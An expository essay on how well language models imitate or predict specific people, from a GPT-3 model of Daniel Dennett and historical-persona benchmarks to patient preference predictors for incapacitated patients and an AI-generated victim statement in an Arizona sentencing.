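Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, on Dennett's works. Dennett wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of ten questions, such as whether dogs feel pain and whether human beings have free will. The researchers presented the same questions to the model as part of an interview. They cut its replies to about the length of Dennett's and, for each question, kept the first four that were long enough and didn't contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett". These rules removed about a third of the replies, but nobody chose among the rest for quality.

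Participants saw all five answers and guessed which one was Dennett's. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time. Random guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or picked one of the five at random, they recognised it about 39% of the time. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the machine's answers than chose Dennett's.

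The 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog were right 48% of the time, nearly as often as the experts, but more than half of these readers had graduate degrees in philosophy. The other 98 participants were college graduates recruited online, who knew only that one answer came from a well-known philosopher. They were right 24% of the time.

On average, the experts did rate Dennett's own answers as sounding more like him, giving them 3.5 on a five-point scale and the machine's answers 2.3 (Schwitzgebel 2022, *Results*).

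The model might have done well by copying Dennett's sentences, in which case the experts would have been recognising his own words. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words*, reports that only five strings of seven or more words from the 40 machine answers also appeared in the training text, along with sixteen strings of six words. They were book titles and stock phrases, such as "there is no such thing as a".

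### Sounding like Dennett, repeating him and thinking like him

A model of an author can be faithful in three ways. It can sound like the author, with the same vocabulary, rhythm and jokes. It can restate the author's published views, or give the view the author would take on a question they have never discussed. Being faithful in one way doesn't guarantee the others. A good parody sounds like the author but gets the views wrong, an encyclopedia article reports the views in a different style, and an old colleague may be able to predict a new opinion without doing either of the other two well.

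The Dennett quiz mostly measures whether a model's answers can pass for his. Participants had to pick out the paragraph that Dennett wrote, whatever positions the others took. Knowing his published views helped them rule out some answers, but the questions covered subjects he had written about for decades, so the quiz is little evidence of how well a model would answer for him on new subjects.

The hardest question for the experts was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts picked his answer. Eleven chose a machine answer that said some existing robots already have beliefs, and eight chose another.

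Those eleven experts misidentified the paragraph's author, but they may have been nearly right about Dennett's views. Schwitzgebel notes that Dennett seems willing to ascribe beliefs to machines in some of his early work. Dennett also told him afterwards that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he did think that a chess computer is a very limited kind of agent, whose moves we predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires. So the answer counted as correct was not quite the one Dennett would have given after more thought.

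A different problem appears in one machine answer to the free-will question, which presented outdated information as current. The model wrote that Dennett was working on a book called *Freedom Evolves*, which would appear the following year. The book came out in 2003, so the statement was about twenty years out of date.

In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett said that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", but that a few were nonsense or plainly got his arguments wrong. A few of the best made points he "would sign on to without further ado". His judgment is better evidence than the experts' guesses of whether the answers matched his views, but it is an informal remark about a mixed set of answers. A reader who couldn't ask Dennett would not have been able to tell which ones were good.

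The researchers did not claim to have reproduced Dennett's thinking. "We didn't create another Daniel Dennett," Schwitzgebel told Vice. He also stressed that the quiz was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. He was sure that experts would soon have noticed the difference in a longer conversation. Dennett was more worried than flattered. He called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted laws against some uses of such systems.

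### What later models add

Later work suggests that style is the easiest of the three to reproduce, if developers train the model on the author's work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) concludes that GPT-4o could not properly imitate an author's style from a prompt alone. After further training on one author's books, it wrote passages that readers preferred to those of expert human writers. With prompting alone, expert readers' ratings of quality and of faithfulness to the author's style correlated at 0.64. With further training, the correlation fell to 0.39. The researchers attribute the drop to the disappearance of clichés and other signs of AI writing, which had lowered both ratings.

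Models can also reproduce the average opinions of groups of thinkers. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated and real physicists and philosophers of science on 30 statements, and the average agreement was similar. For the physicists, the prompt gave little more than a research area and a career stage. But the average opinions of physicists are easier to reproduce than those of one particular physicist, as Suchecki and Florès found with survey respondents.

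A test of the third kind of fidelity has to compare ideas and ignore wording. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) describes a test in which one model writes a research proposal as a particular scientist and a second model compares it with the scientist's real proposal on a five-point scale. A proposal with the same problem and core idea scores 4 even if its method differs, and only one with the same technical essence scores 5. The same approach would have worked with Dennett. The researchers could have chosen questions his writings didn't address and had him judge which positions were his without knowing the source of each.

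That option disappears when the author dies. In June 2022 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released a chatbot that answered yes-or-no questions as Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice who had died in 2020. According to Business Insider's *An AI bot tried to emulate Ruth Bader Ginsburg's thinking* (2022), the chatbot drew on about 600,000 of her words from legal opinions, interviews and speeches. Gizmodo reports that Paul Schiff Berman, one of her former law clerks, found it inaccurate on the finer points of some legal questions and on how she spoke and wrote.

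Berman could at least compare those answers with what he knew of her, but there was nothing to compare other answers with. Mediaite's headline *‘2000 Mules Is a Very Good Movie’* quotes the chatbot's verdict on a 2022 film alleging fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Ginsburg died before that election, so she could not have commented on the film in any opinion or speech. A judicial opinion is also poor evidence of what a judge thinks about most things, because it gives legal reasons for deciding one case.

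### Predicting the second half of an autobiography

Researchers can still test a model of a dead author by holding back part of what the author wrote. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, did this with autobiographies by 14 people, from Saint Augustine to the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša. A program used the first half of each book to write a profile of about 5,000 words on how the person tended to reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the person would respond in situations taken from the second half. Five models scored each prediction against the book:

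- 1: the model refuses to answer or discusses the wrong person
- 2: it makes a wrong prediction
- 3: it finds the right subject area but the wrong outcome
- 4: it gets the general direction right
- 5: it predicts the specific outcome

Given only the writer's identity, the model averaged 2 or less for nine of the 14 writers. For these nine, the profile raised the score by 0.68 on average, the whole first half of the book raised it by 0.91, and the profile combined with a list of facts from the first half raised it by 0.89. The profile thus gave about three-quarters of the improvement that the first half did, though it was only a small fraction of the book's length.

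The scores remained low, however. A writer who started at 2 or less and gained 0.89 would end below 3, the score for a wrong outcome in the right subject area. Some of the gain could also have come from fewer refusals, without any better understanding of the person. Without extra information, 41.2% of the model's answers contained a refusal or hedge, compared with 0.4% when it had the facts and the profile. A refusal scores 1 and a wrong prediction scores 2. If all of these answers had been refusals and had turned into wrong predictions, the average would have risen by about 0.4.

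Gulaya tested whether any profile would help by giving the model someone else's. In this comparison, the right profile raised the score by 0.35, randomly swapped profiles raised it by 0.15, and deliberately mismatched ones lowered it by 0.25. So the content of the profile matters, but more than a third of the benefit came from having some historical person's way of reasoning in the prompt.

Gulaya develops the software that writes the profiles, and models did all the scoring, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The test is still closer than the Dennett quiz to predicting a view on a new question, because the material given to the model did not include the situations it was tested on. But the same person wrote both halves, often late in life and to present one picture of themselves. A model could therefore do well by learning how Augustine portrays himself, without learning how he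 behaved.

### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

A model playing a historical figure also has to avoid using later knowledge. Charles Darwin's contemporaries believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, an idea physicists later abandoned. A model playing Darwin will readily assert that the aether exists. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether the role changes what the model internally treats as true.

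The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to tell 800 true statements from 800 false ones using only the model's internal activity as it processed them. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They then created 15 historical personas, ten of real people and five of general types, and measured how the probe scored false statements that each persona would have believed. They ran their main tests on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key ones on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

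Prompting made the model adopt the persona's identity in every test but barely changed what it represented as true. Fine-tuning on 300 questions and answers in character did little more, raising the score for the persona's false beliefs by 0.05 on Llama. A more thorough method trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself as that character. This raised the score by 0.12 on Llama and 0.09 on Qwen, but the models were still far from treating the beliefs as true. The largest shift, 0.28, came from a comparison with no historical persona, in which training on bad medical advice made the model more receptive to statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

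Sturgeon and colleagues also had each model state a belief in character, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama stood by 14% of the persona's outdated beliefs and 65% of those still considered true. After the more thorough training, it stood by 62% of the outdated ones.

The model often gave way while still speaking as the character, and a user could easily mistake this for the character's own open-mindedness. Someone who argues with a simulated Darwin about inheritance may learn only how quickly a modern model returns to modern biology. To estimate what Darwin would have believed with better information, they would need to know how he would have responded to the evidence.

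Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may detect whether a statement is plausible or coherent rather than whether the model "believes" it. This is a real concern with outdated beliefs, which are more plausible than most falsehoods. The probe's scores have some connection with behaviour, because the models were more likely to defend higher-scoring statements, but the correlation was only 0.21.

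### A model that has never read a modern book

Developers can try to keep all modern knowledge out of a model by training it only on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion text fragments from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. They chose that cutoff because US copyright on earlier works had expired.

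Newer text was hard to keep out of the training data because some old documents contain later introductions or footnotes and others carry the wrong date. Despite a program meant to filter out anachronisms, Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and of the division of Germany that followed.

Turning Talkie into a chatbot exposed it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained it on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, which avoided modern examples of chat. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies, and also trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version answered in lists, like a modern web article. The assistant default can therefore affect even a model whose original training text ends in 1930.

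Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, argue that using such models is still better than telling a modern one to forget everything after 1930, which doesn't reliably work. They had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict the model's judgments on morally contested situations. People tend to think that past generations were more moral than the present one, and talking to Talkie weakened that belief more than talking to GPT-5.5 did. However, Yakura and colleagues say that these conversations don't show what people in the past believed. The participants changed their minds about the past because of a simulation that nobody had shown to be accurate on the subject.

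### Recognising old prose and writing it

To check that accuracy, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) draws 866 questions from 187 English-language texts of 1831–1930. The texts include diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers avoided famous authors, whose words a model might have memorised. Some questions ask for a fact or a missing phrase. The hardest ask for a passage, such as one a particular magazine might have printed in 1903 about the fate of the soul after death.

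The researchers score models in two ways. In the first, they compare how probable a model finds the genuine answer with how probable it finds three to seven wrong ones. This works only for open models. In the second, the model writes its own answer. For the hardest questions, another model (from the Claude family) compares that answer with each genuine and wrong one in pairs. The researchers turn the results into a rating, much as chess ratings come from matches. If an answer has strength *a* and a rival has strength *b*, then:

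P(the judge prefers the answer) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

An answer three times as strong as its rival would win 75% of comparisons. The researchers set the scale so that a genuine passage from the period, scored as if a model had written it, averages 90 out of 100. The table shows the results for questions that ask for a passage.

| Model | Genuine answer rated most probable | Score for its own writing |
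|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base version | 24.9% | 12.6 |
| Talkie, chat version | 23.8% | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.5% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | not measured | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not measured | 71.4 |

Talkie is the best of the open models at picking out the genuine passage, but not by enough to be useful. Each question has one right answer and three to seven wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 13–25% of the time. Modern models can do worse than guessing because they favour wrong answers written in modern prose. The commercial models are far ahead in free writing, probably because they are much larger and better at following instructions.

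A model that scores well on free writing can produce at least one acceptable answer, which may be enough for a classroom chatbot. But a historian who wants to know how common an attitude was, or when it changed, needs a model whose probabilities match those of the period's writing, and no model in the test matched them closely enough.

Even the best models wrote passages that fell well short of real ones. GPT-6 Astra matched the style of a given date to within about four years, but it exaggerated whatever makes old prose sound old. In its imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters said "thee" and "thou" where those in real novels would not have, and female characters were too pious. The model was caricaturing a period rather than a social group. On a separate test of whether text looked like human writing, GPT-6 Astra scored 23.7 out of 100. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers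 fine-tuned on period text scored 88.4, but became much worse at filling in missing phrases.

When the researchers showed reasoning models one of their own weak answers beside the genuine one, the models picked the genuine one 71–84% of the time. Underwood and colleagues therefore suspect that the first convincing historical chatbot may come from a model that has extensive knowledge of history and criticises its own drafts, rather than from one with no knowledge of anything after 1930.

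One weakness of the benchmark is that Claude models did the judging, so Underwood and colleagues left Anthropic's models out of the ranking. They also checked the scores against human readers. For each 10-point lead, readers were only about 5 percentage points more likely than chance to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer.

### Two views of Macaulay

One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official, was to the start of Western education in India. The genuine answer comes from a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had introduced Western education, and that the Hindu College opened long before Macaulay's memorandum on the subject. One of the wrong answers is also an authentic period text, from an 1882 report in which a colonial government commission credited Macaulay's advocacy with deciding the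 matter in favour of English.

Both texts are in English, deal with the same events and appeared only forty years apart. A request for "the view at the time" has no correct answer here. A model could give the official view, which would leave out Basu's, or combine the two into a moderate position that neither writer held. Asking for "a Victorian view" has the same problem because the label hides the disagreement. Underwood and colleagues point out that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now.

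For this reason every question in *Chronologic* comes with a description of its context, such as the writer's occupation or the type of book. To test whether models use these descriptions, the researchers shuffled them, so that GPT-5.4 answered each question from the wrong point of view. Its score for writing passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The descriptions help, but GPT-5.4 kept four-fifths of its score with the wrong ones, so much of that score comes from general skill.

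### What people did not publish

Even when given a specific context, a model can draw only on views that someone wrote down. A clergyman might preach against divorce for thirty years, then quietly change his mind after his daughter's marriage fails. He would leave thirty years of sermons against divorce and perhaps no record of the change. Diaries and letters record some such doubts, but few survive and fewer are published. A model trained on his collected works would argue fluently against divorce and sound exactly like him, even though he had changed his mind.

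Further training on an author's complete works mixes early and late views, even when the author changed position in print. The model's answers can then fail to match Dennett at any one point in his life, as when it announced a book that had been out for almost two decades. Dating each text would help to separate the periods of an author's life, but it would not help with views the author dropped without saying so.

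Most people in the past published nothing. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that their sources come disproportionately from elites, and that testing a model of people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would require a very different benchmark. Inspectors, employers and novelists wrote most of what survives about a mill worker of that year, so a model asked to speak as that worker has mainly outsiders' accounts to draw on. Wang and colleagues suspected the same problem with simulated blind and non-binary people, but no mill workers from 1850 are alive to ask.

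## Predicting what a patient who cannot speak would choose

In a hospital, a guess about what a patient who can't speak would choose may decide whether the patient lives. Doctors can't ask a woman in a coma whether they should restart her heart if it stops. If she left no instructions, many countries expect a surrogate, usually a close relative, to choose what she would have chosen. This standard is called *substituted judgment*.

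*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits the standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she could, and a moral claim that others should then do it. Better prediction can help only with the first part. Prediction would matter less if people wrote their wishes down, but most never do, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that existing documents often fail to cover the situation that arises.

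### How often relatives guess right

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what they want, so they describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can answer, and separately ask their relatives to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. For dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%.

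*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found similar figures more recently, comparing what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. On cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), 27.3% were wrong and others did not know. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well.

These percentages can make people seem better at predicting a patient's choices than they are. In the Swiss sample, 94.6% would forgo all life-prolonging treatment if an accident or stroke left them unlikely to regain their faculties. Partners predicted this correctly 81.3% of the time, so a stranger who always answered "forgo" would have been right more often.

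Researchers can correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* shows how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted it, and the same share of surrogates said they would, so chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this, is therefore only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement.

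Patients also change their minds, so we shouldn't expect any predictor to be 100% accurate. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

### From population averages to a model of one patient

If relatives predict a patient's choice little better than a guess based on what most people want, a computer could make that guess. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule that used no facts about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the review's 68%, probably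 because the scenarios that could be scored this way were easier.

Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes large surveys that would record people's backgrounds, values and treatment choices, and a statistical model that would use these data to estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose.

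Critics objected that this treats a patient as a sample of his group. Suppose 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced dementia. That is good evidence of what one such man would choose, but it has nothing to do with his own reasons.

To get round this, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a predictor called P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material from the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. They argued that its predictions would more directly reflect the patient's own reasons and values.

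They had not completed a detailed prototype when they defended the idea two years later, but other researchers have tested two similar methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict who would want CPR. Its statistical models, which used no personal texts, were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the people's partners. The gain over always predicting the most common answer was modest, since 63.3% of Meier and colleagues' sample from the same Swiss survey wanted CPR.

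The Singapore prototype does use a language model. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people aged 40 and over trained a GPT-4o system to act as their proxy. They selected goals and daily activities that mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and said whether they would want CPR. They saw the system's recommendation and its reasons only after answering.

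Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a Singapore team developing a P4, cites the 86.7% figure. But in nine of the 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and agreed only after reading the system's reasons. The system matched the original choice in 56 cases, or 75%. The reasons may have reminded people of what they valued, or may have persuaded them to change their minds. An unconscious patient can't be reminded or persuaded, so 75% is the better guide. Giving the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 choices.

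| Who or what predicted | Choice | Right | Right if always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss partners | Forgoing life-prolonging treatment | 81.3% | 94.6% |
| Surrogates in the stroke study | Taking a clot-dissolving drug | 96% | 97.5% |
| Swiss statistical model | CPR | 70.6% | About 63% |
| GPT-4o in Singapore | CPR in five scenarios | 75% | 71% |

The last column is a little unfair to the predictors, because someone must survey people to learn the most common answer. The Singapore figure also relies on hindsight, because it comes from the same 15 people.

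### The case for building it

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply to every published criticism they could find. Their main argument is that a predictor only has to improve on current practice. Relatives are wrong about what a patient would choose about a third of the time and find the task distressing, and some patients have no relatives. In a Singapore study, six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they would trust to speak for them. Decades of campaigning have persuaded few people to write advance directives, and a review they cite found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Under their proposal, doctors and families would still make the decision.

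They cite the interview twins of Park and colleagues and say that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the surrogates' 68%. The 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers, whereas the 68% is raw. If patients repeated their own choices 80% of the time, the same adjustment would raise the surrogates' score to 85% too. The tasks also differ, since the survey questions often had more than two options.

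A suggestion they take from two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, seems stronger. The model could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, and the patient could correct it. That would test the prediction against the only person who knows the answer and leave a document the patient had approved.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the article's authors, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

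### Objections to a personal predictor

Emails and purchases record what someone did when healthy, but the treatment decision concerns a condition they may never have imagined. Critics add that patients are poor at predicting their own preferences. Earp and colleagues correctly reply that relatives and advance directives face the same difficulty, but that doesn't make old emails more informative.

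They also say that P4 should follow a person's deeper values, even when the person would actually have chosen differently. If a morbid fear of needles would have led someone to refuse an intravenous drug, for example, the model should disregard the fear. This is close to estimating what the person would endorse on reflection. But every accuracy figure so far compares a prediction with what people say they would choose, so a predictor that correctly discounted the fear of needles would be scored as wrong. Somebody also has to decide which of a patient's wishes come from fears that should be discounted and which come from values.

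Others worry about using social media posts, because people post the version of their life they want others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that interviews, questionnaires and health records could be used instead, and that people also perform when planning their care, for instance by playing up religion or family. Some people may express themselves more honestly online than in person. The reply is reasonable, but a model can't tell which posts were honest, and fine-tuning on them would teach it the image people present along with their real views.

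Another objection is that a prediction does not give the patient's own reasons. Starke and Jox, who went on to help build the Swiss model, argued that respecting patients means understanding the reasoning behind their preferences. Earp and colleagues doubt this, arguing that if a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know that, whatever his reasons. They add that P4 could offer reasons for relatives to judge. Their example is a 1990 email in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke.

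*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) uses this kind of example to argue against P4s. If John's email exists, his family should read it. They would see when he wrote it and to whom, and might know whether he was joking. Fine-tuning removes this context. If no such evidence exists, the model relies on patterns from other people's text, and the family can't tell when this happens. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that quotes relevant statements word for word, with date and source, sorted into those for and against a treatment.

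The dilemma leaves out a middle case. A patient may have left many small clues, such as remarks about a disabled friend or a refusal of earlier surgery, none of which settles the matter alone. Relatives would have to combine these clues, and Meier and colleagues note that surrogates often project their own wishes onto the patient. A model might combine the clues better. But the results for digital twins are discouraging, and in one experiment, searching a person's messages captured their opinions better than fine-tuning did, which favours Marchegiani's tool.

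Earp and colleagues regard the model's tendency to fall back on common views as a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning outweighs the original training. They quote another commentator's advice to "build them and find out". A test would have to include many patients with unusual wishes, since a model that fell back on common views would still predict everyone else's wishes well.

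Families may also find it hard to dispute a machine's prediction of what the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues propose making the tool optional and starting with small studies. One of their reviewers thought relatives would feel pressure to use even an optional tool.

### Which distortions could change a treatment

Nobody has measured whether medical predictors show the distortions found in simulated survey respondents, so any effect on treatment has to be inferred. The most obvious danger is flattening, where a model gives everyone the most common answer. In the Swiss sample, a model that did this for life-prolonging treatment would be right 94.6% of the time and wrong about all of the roughly 5% who want it. If doctors followed the model, those patients would die against their wishes, despite the model's high accuracy score.

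A model could also do harm by making a patient's views too consistent. If they had little hope of recovery, 94.6% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment, while 63.3% want CPR in their current health, so at least 58% must hold both views. Meier and colleagues describe this combination as inconsistent, but the two questions concern different states of health. A model that favors consistent answers might infer from a patient's refusal of life support that they would also refuse CPR, even when they would have recovered.

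Over-determination would have a similar effect if one value dominated the model's answer. Just over half of the Swiss participants rated not being a burden as very important, and at least 15% of all participants did so but also wanted CPR. In the Singapore study, GPT-4o's prompt included goals of this kind. The study was too small to show whether the system gave them too much weight, but the survey experiments suggest that a model would.

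Disability is another likely source of error. Models have sounded like sighted people imagining blindness. Similarly, a model speaking for a patient who can no longer walk may reflect healthy people's dread of that condition and recommend less treatment than someone who had adapted to it would want.

The assistant default could push predictions toward more treatment or less. A calm, well-informed simulated patient might refuse CPR that a frightened real one would have demanded, and the family would not know whether the model had predicted the patient's own choice or a calmer, better-informed one. Framing leakage could also occur through the doctor's wording, since "Would he want us to do everything?" and "Would he want to be kept alive by machines?" may get different answers. Wording can sway relatives too, but a hospital that relied on one model would repeat its errors across patients.

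### Who wrote Christopher Pelkey's statement

In November 2021, Gabriel Paul Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, after ten people had spoken in Pelkey's support, the court watched a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey spoke. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), the likeness introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", then told Horcasitas that the two of them could probably have been friends in another life and that it believed in forgiveness.

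Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script to reflect that he was a forgiving person, The Copper Courier reports. Software supplied the face and the voice, but no model predicted what he would have said. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes the judge, Todd Lang, who told the family that they had demanded the maximum sentence and yet "allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it". Lang added that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. He then imposed 10.5 years, where the prosecution had asked for nine.

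Horcasitas appealed. The state and Pelkey's family argued that the video clearly credited his sister and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered resentencing. The court found that the video wasn't reliable (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes another line from the script, in which the figure calls the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was.

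The video presented Wales's estimate of her brother's view, which may have been a good one. Surrogates often attribute their own wishes to the patient, but Wales wrote a speech of forgiveness even though her family wanted the harshest sentence. She could have told the court in her own voice that he would have forgiven Horcasitas. Using his face and voice added no evidence about Pelkey, but it made his sister's opinion sound like his own testimony. Even Lang, who credited the family with the phrase "as you saw it," went on in his next remark to treat a gap in Wales's script as something Pelkey had chosen not to say.

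The patient's emails would shape a patient preference predictor's answer, but so would millions of strangers' texts, the developers' training and the doctor's wording. A lawyer could ask Wales why she thought her brother would forgive, but none of these people could explain why the model predicted that the patient would refuse CPR. The hospital could still rerun the model without the patient's records, or with somebody else's, much as Gulaya swapped the profiles of historical writers. If the prediction stayed the same, the patient's records had made no difference to it, even if the patient would have agreed with it.

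## Simulating how 391 people changed their minds

Researchers can check a simulated change of mind by questioning real people before and after they read an argument. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, with a sample of 391 people matched to the UK population by gender, age and ethnicity.

The participants gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, they saw a statement randomly worded for or against, such as "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" or its opposite. They rated it from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and said how familiar they were with the topic. They then read three comments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some participants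 got mostly supportive comments, some mostly opposing ones and some fairly neutral ones. Finally, they rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated how each participant's rating changed on each topic, 1,173 changes in all. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic, real first rating, and the same three comments.

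### Right on average, wrong about individuals

For five of the six models, the simulated second ratings were not reliably higher or lower than the real ones. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, was off by 0.12 points on average. But the typical error for a single person was much larger, from 0.64 to 0.90 points depending on the model.

Both results can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the first calculation. In this made-up example, six people rate a statement before and after reading some comments.

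| | Before | After (real) | After (simulated) | Simulated minus real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Bea | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Carl | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dina | −2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Ed | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fay | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The differences in the last column add up to zero, so the simulation has no bias, but its prediction for each person is off by a full point. Predicting that all six people would keep their first rating would have been more accurate, with an average error of 0.67, because only Ed and Fay changed their minds.

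The absence of bias is useful for estimating the average opinion after a campaign, but not for knowing what Ed thinks now.

Some of the error in predicting individuals may come from people's own inconsistency. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) asked people how a new circumstance would change their opinion, for example whether they would accept surveillance cameras if the footage were kept for only two days. Thirteen people answered again two weeks later, and their answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.68 on a five-point scale. If Pohl's participants were that inconsistent, the best models were about as accurate as anyone could expect. However, thirteen people is a very small sample, and imagining a change in policy is a different task from reading comments. In *HugAgent*, the models' errors were about twice as large as the people's inconsistency.

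### Too many small steps

The made-up table also shows two of the biases that Pohl and colleagues found in all six models. The simulated people changed their ratings more often than real people, but by smaller and less varied amounts, and too many of them were neutral.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, also found that models changed their ratings more than people did. The models simulated 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or fuel, seen other participants' ratings and reasons, and been able to revise their own ratings. In 11 of the 12 models, revisions followed the other participants' opinions more closely than real people's revisions did, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

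In *HugAgent*, by contrast, models tended to keep opinions the same when people changed theirs. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's answer would change, but 89% of the time about the direction of the change. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a chat model may make a change because the prompt mentions that it can, but they did not test this. The two studies used different prompts and different kinds of new information, and either difference could explain why the models were too changeable in one and too stable in the other.

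The wording of the statement also affected the simulated changes. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated people who had seen the statement in favour of basic income, their support fell by 0.54 points, compared with only 0.05 for those who had seen the opposing statement. Real people's support fell by about the same amount with either wording, 0.43 and 0.36 points. This is framing leakage, but the reverse of sycophancy, because the simulated people moved away from the statement they had been shown.

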